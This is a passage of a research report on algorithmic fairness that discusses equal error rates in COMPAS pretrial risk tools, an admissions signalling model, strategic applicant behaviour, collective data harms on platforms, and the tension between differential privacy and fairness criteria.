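Results from newer benchmarks mostly agree, with practical caveats. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found post-processing most reliable for models trained on artificial records generated to protect privacy, although one of the three post-processing methods it tested gave erratic results. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined training-time methods with post-processing, as Bechavod and Ligett had done, and the results usually fell between those of either approach alone.

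Narla tested a popular post-processing tool in eight evaluations. When set to equalise the rate of positive predictions between groups, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was large. The count rose to 13 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 test records (one COMPAS group had a single member). In the remaining case, the tool had set its thresholds on records that the model had almost memorised, and using fresh records fixed the problem. Where the gap was already below 0.05, the tool widened it in three of four cases, so it is worth checking that the gap is large enough to need correcting before using post-processing.

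### Should error rates be equal?

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools, but it never passed. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues cite it in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* as an example of lawmakers proposing a flawed standard.

The 2018 version uses COMPAS data to explain the objection. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of violent reoffending is at least 25%. Police rearrested 21% of the black defendants and 12% of the white ones for violent offences, so more black defendants meet that threshold, including more who would not have reoffended. The false positive rates differ even though the court applies the same standard to everyone.

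To equalise those rates with the least overall harm, the court would need a threshold of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The 2018 text prints these numbers the other way round, which contradicts its statement that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that if the victims of violence mostly live in the offender's own community, the more lenient threshold would also harm black communities.

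False positive rates can even improve for bad reasons. If prosecutors began charging many low-risk black people with minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall, although nobody would be better off. Long gives another case, in which the state uses the same risk scores to give cash to people likely to be rearrested. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to have higher risk scores than other defendants to get the money.

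The best reply is that a single threshold is fair only under assumptions that courts may not meet. The risk estimates must be accurate, and a mistake must do the same harm whoever the defendant is, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. The estimates must also predict the right outcome. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, a 25% risk of rearrest corresponds to a lower risk of reoffending for a black defendant than for a white one, and the single threshold treats the black defendant more harshly. This is a serious problem for the single threshold, but equal error rates share it because researchers compute them from the same arrests.

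Supporters of equal error rates also argue that the rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. This would make sense if the gap came from poor information, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that risk estimates on the COMPAS data ranked black defendants about as accurately as white ones. The argument may hold in other cases, such as their example of a bank that scores applicants only by postcode and so turns away creditworthy black applicants, even though its scores are calibrated. A gap in false negative rates could reveal this problem. The remedy would be to use the information the bank had ignored, which a penalty on the gap does not supply.

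## Economic models and legal arguments: unfairness outside the classifier

The admissions model of Immorlica and colleagues shows that an unprejudiced university can apply one standard to two groups of equally able students and still make very different errors about them, if it receives different information about each group.

### A school that chooses what to report

Every student in the model is either strong or weak. The university gains as much from admitting a strong student as it loses from admitting a weak one, so it admits anyone who is at least 50% likely to be strong. Two schools have the same share of strong students. Each school sees a good or bad grade for every student, and the grade is right with a known probability.

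One school passes its students' grades on to the university. The other sends only recommendations, and it chooses the rule for giving them that gets the most students admitted. It cannot lie about the rule. The university knows the rule, perhaps from watching how earlier students turned out, but does not see the grades behind any one recommendation.

Suppose each school has 100 students, 40 of them strong, and grades are 80% accurate. On average, 44 students get good grades, 32 of them strong and 12 weak. The other 56 get bad grades, and 8 of them are strong. At the first school, a student with a good grade has a 73% chance of being strong, and a student with a bad grade has a 14% chance, so the university admits the 44 and rejects the rest.

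The second school recommends the same 44 and adds a random half of the students with bad grades, which brings in 4 more strong students and 24 more weak ones. Its 72 recommended students are then 36 strong and 36 weak. The university can't tell them apart, and it breaks even by taking them all. The model assumes that it admits students when it is indifferent. (If it didn't, the school could recommend very slightly fewer.)

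The false positive rate, here the share of weak students admitted, is 20% at the first school and 60% at the second. The false negative rate is 20% at the first and 10% at the second, so strong students also do better at the school that hides its grades. Separation and sufficiency both fail, although both could hold because the base rates are equal. Separation fails because the error rates differ, and sufficiency fails because an admitted student is 73% likely to be strong if she comes from the first school but only 50% likely if she comes from the second.

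More accurate grades widen the gap. With 40% strong students, the formulas in the paper give these admission rates:

| Accuracy of grades | School that reports grades | School that chooses recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 70% | 46% | 64% |
| 80% | 44% | 72% |
| 90% | 42% | 77% |
| 100% | 40% | 80% |

More accurate grading hurts the first school because most students are weak, so grading errors produce more undeserved good grades than undeserved bad ones. It helps the second school because knowing with more certainty which students are strong lets the school group more weak students with them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the second school's advantage can reach a factor of two but no more.

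### Adding a standardised test

A test that both the school and the university can see ought to restore some of the hidden information. Whether it narrows the gap depends on how accurate it is. These are the results when grades are 70% accurate and 40% of students are strong:

| Test | School that reports grades | School that chooses recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 64% |
| 60% accurate | 46% | 71% |
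| 70% accurate | 25% | 46% |
| 80% accurate | 44% | 44% |

When the test is 70% accurate, a student with a high score is about 61% likely to be strong, so the university will admit her if it learns nothing else. The second school recommends all its high scorers, whatever their grades, so the university learns nothing else about them and admits them. The first school reports grades, which are as accurate as the test, so a bad grade exactly cancels a high score. A student with both is 40% likely to be strong, the same as before her grade and score were known, and the university rejects her. Both schools lose places, but the first loses more. The test raises the share of strong students the university rejects from 30% to 51% at the first school and from 20% to 30% at the second.

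The test that is 60% accurate widens the gap in a different way. It is too weak to change any decision about the first school's students. At the second school, weak students who happened to score well get in, and the school can still get low scorers with good grades admitted. Once the test is 80% accurate, the university decides by the score alone and the gap disappears.

The university makes better decisions overall with the 70% test than without it, so it has a reason to adopt the test even though the test increases the inequality.

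Changing several of the model's assumptions could change the result. The model assumes that the university has unlimited places. A university with few places would take the first school's well-graded students before the second school's recommended ones, since 73% beats 50% in the example. The second school would then have to become more selective. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that limited places could also make matters worse, if the advantaged school had more accurate grades and could get some of its students picked first. They also expect coaching and repeated test-taking to add to the advantage. The model also assumes that the university cannot commit in advance to rejecting everyone from a school that withholds grades. If it could, the second school might release its grades, because some admissions are better than none.

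The programme of ACM FAccT (2021), a computing conference on fairness, lists a keynote by Ligett called "In Praise of (Flawed) Mathematical Models". That title would suit this model, because it identifies a cause of unequal error rates that an audit of the university's own decision rule would miss, but it can't be used to measure how much of a real gap comes from that cause.

### When applicants change their own data

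Applicants also respond to the rules used to judge them. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that this can help a decision-maker learn which features affect the outcome. Suppose past records show that applicants' high school grades and the make of car their parents drive to visit day both predict success at university. If the university gives weight to cars, families will rent expensive ones. Cars will then predict success less well, and the university will reduce their weight when it next fits its formula to the data. Giving weight to grades encourages studying, which does improve later results, so the university will keep that weight.

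The main theorem covers a linear formula that the decision-maker refits periodically by least squares. After enough people have responded, the formula's weights approach the true effect of every feature, if the decision-maker uses a particular rule to choose among formulas that fit equally well.

The theorem requires each person to put all her effort into the single feature that raises her score most for that effort, and changing one feature must not change the others. The changes must also be real. Someone who cheats in an exam raises her score without learning the material, so her outcome can't show whether learning it matters. Finally, the decision-maker must see outcomes for everyone, including people with low scores, which a bank with only partial feedback does not.

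This model has no groups, so it proves nothing directly about fairness. It might improve fairness by moving a university away from proxies such as cars, but families who cannot afford the rental would be at a disadvantage while the university was still learning.

### Harms that one person cannot see

Ligett's legal and policy papers, like the signalling model, are about who controls information, but in these papers online platforms hold the advantage. She and Kobbi Nissim, a co-inventor of differential privacy, lead the Data Co-ops Project. It combines technical and legal responses to data harms ranging from discrimination to loss of trust in institutions, according to Princeton University's *Data Privacy is Important, but it's not Enough*.

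Differential privacy guarantees that changing any one person's record changes the probability of any result of a computation by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Programmers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

That guarantee limits what a result reveals about one person's record, but it does not stop a platform from learning a pattern across millions of users and applying it to someone new. A platform could satisfy differential privacy while learning which shopping habits are typical of people over 50, and then stop showing job advertisements to anyone with those habits. A 55-year-old user could not have prevented this by withholding her record, because the pattern hardly depended on it.

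Ligett and Nissim (2023), in *We Need to Focus on How Our Data Is Used*, call for attention to how data is used as well as how it is shared. Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett (2023), in *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms*, develop the legal case. They distinguish an "outgoing vector", the data people send to platforms, from an "incoming vector", the personalised content they receive. In their view, most proposed remedies treat data and harm as individual matters, although the content one user sees depends heavily on data about other users.

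Job advertising is their clearest example. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that seven employers had broken federal law by advertising on Facebook in ways that excluded women or older workers. Someone who never sees an advertisement cannot know that other people did. Only a comparison across many users can reveal the pattern, and at present only the platforms may be able to make that comparison.

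Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose letting a third party continuously see what platforms know about a large, representative population and how this correlates with the content those people receive. They argue that this is possible without sacrificing privacy.

The argument is persuasive about detection, because identifying discrimination between groups by definition requires comparing them. It is less useful for deciding what to do next. If the third party finds that men see an engineering advertisement twice as often as women, it still has to decide whether to compare all men with all women or only those qualified for the job. This is again the choice between independence and separation, and more transparency does not resolve it. The third party would also need very sensitive data, so it matters a great deal who runs it and what else they may do with the data.

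In *The Collective Aspect of Job Seekers' Data Rights*, Ligett and Gordon-Tapiero (2025) begin their discussion of hiring with the history of trade unions. A single worker has little bargaining power, so workers won fair wages and safe conditions by asserting rights together. The comparison suits automated hiring in one respect, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, while a body acting for many applicants could look for a pattern. But job seekers are harder to organise than employees because they are scattered across employers, they compete with one another, and most stop looking once they are hired.

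### Protecting sensitive data and measuring bias

Comparing error rates across racial groups requires some information about race. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* explains that organisations often lack this information for legal and practical reasons. Withholding it may also make a fairness criterion unattainable, as Benger and Ligett proved for sufficiency.

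The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses this problem with an exception in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk AI systems may process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The exception makes measurement possible, but a provider that never collected the data still has to persuade people to provide it.

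Differential privacy looks like a natural compromise because it lets an analyst use sensitive records while limiting what the results reveal about each person. As of late 2025, no publication title listed on Ligett's *Research* page combined differential privacy with a fairness criterion.

Rachel Cummings, a former doctoral student of Ligett's, and her co-authors proved in 2019 that differential privacy can rule out exact equal opportunity, which requires one of the two error rates to match across groups.

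Under the strict form of privacy defined above, if a learning algorithm has some chance of producing a certain decision rule from one set of records, changing one record can reduce that chance but cannot make it zero. Changing records one at a time can turn any set into any other of the same size, so the algorithm has some chance of producing the same rule from any of them. If the algorithm guarantees exact fairness, the rule must therefore have equal error rates on every possible set of records, which is true only of a rule that treats everybody identically.

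Cummings and her co-authors also showed that a private algorithm can achieve approximately equal error rates, which is all most people would ask for. In practice, this is harder for small groups. At ε = 0.1, the standard method changes a count by about 10 people on average. For a group with 5,000 true negatives, this moves the measured false positive rate by about 0.2 percentage points. For a group with 50, it moves the rate by about 20 points, which would hide most of the gaps in this report's experiments. More data would help, but members of small minorities may have the most to fear from sharing theirs.

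### Changing the setting of the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) thinks researchers run into the conflict between separation and sufficiency because they study the moment of decision in isolation. He calls this approach "formal" fairness. A college would be fair in this sense if it assessed grades and test scores accurately and treated similar applicants alike. But if black children have had worse schools, its admissions would reproduce that inequality.

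Green's alternative, "substantive" fairness, starts from the social hierarchy around the decision. The aim is to reduce both the inequalities that feed into the decision and the harm to people it goes against.

Neither reform refutes the impossibility theorem. The first can bring base rates closer together, and equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions. The second makes it matter less which criterion fails. If a court responded to a high risk score with a reminder of the hearing date and a lift to the courthouse, a higher false positive rate for black defendants would do much less harm than when the response is jail. But such reforms take time, and a judge who must decide today whether to detain someone still needs a standard.

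The signalling model partly fits Green's approach, because it places the source of unfairness in the schools. It also suggests that equal base rates may not be enough, since its two groups start with equal ability and still end up with unequal error rates. But it excludes the unequal schooling in Green's example, and the remedy it examines, a test, is another change to the admissions procedure. Green rejects building substantive equality into a formal model, so he would probably not count this one as an answer.

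The papers on personalisation and job seekers are closer to what Green wants. They treat the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals as part of the problem, and the personalisation paper proposes a new body to deal with it. This work pays much less attention to the second half of Green's programme. The signalling model, for example, counts how many students the university admits but has no term for what happens to those it rejects.
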